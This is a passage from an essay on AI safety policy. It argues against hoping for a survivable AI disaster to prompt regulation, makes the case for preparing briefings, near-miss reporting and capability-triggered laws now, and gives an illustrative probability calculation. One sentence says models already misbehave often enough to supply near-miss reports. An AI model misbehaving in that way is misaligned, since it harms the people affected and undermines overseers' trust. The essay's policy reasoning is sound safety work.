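Hoping for an accident that kills 1,000 people means accepting certain deaths for a reduction in risk that might not happen. The accident might instead speed up a race, as Sputnik did. Someone who wants an accident also has less reason to report a flaw that could cause one. If that hope becomes public, companies and bereaved families will reasonably ask whether the person should have any role in safety policy.

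AI researchers can prepare for an accident without hoping for one. They can keep a bill ready for the week after an accident while doing everything possible to prevent it, just as surgeons plan for train crashes and earthquake engineers study collapsed buildings without wanting more to collapse. Someone who hopes for a small disaster could argue that a private wish hurts nobody and that a small disaster would be better than extinction. It would be better, but a person can prefer a small disaster to extinction without wanting either to happen.

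### If the feared harm is irreversible

Experts who fear extinction cannot rely on a plan that needs a disaster first. Accident investigations and plans for the first days after an incident are useful only if a survivable incident occurs. Briefings and exercises do not depend on one, and neither does near-miss reporting, because models already misbehave often enough to provide material. A draft law needs a political opening, but an election or a startling new model can provide it. Legislators can also write rules that take effect when tests show that a model has a specified capability. Companies' own policies already tie safeguards to such thresholds, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

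Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a survivable incident happens in time, and a 40 percent chance that a prepared expert could then get a good law passed. Waiting for the incident gives her a 20 percent chance of success. Suppose also that briefing legislators now has a 15 percent chance of working. Waiting is better if she can do only one. But both plans need a clear explanation, a draft law and people in government who trust her, so most of the work is the same. If she starts now and keeps the draft ready in case the briefings fail, her chance rises to 32 percent.

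These numbers are invented. A failed early campaign could make a later one harder by turning the issue into a partisan fight, but with these numbers, waiting would be the better plan only if early briefing cut her later chance of success from 20 percent to below about 6 percent.
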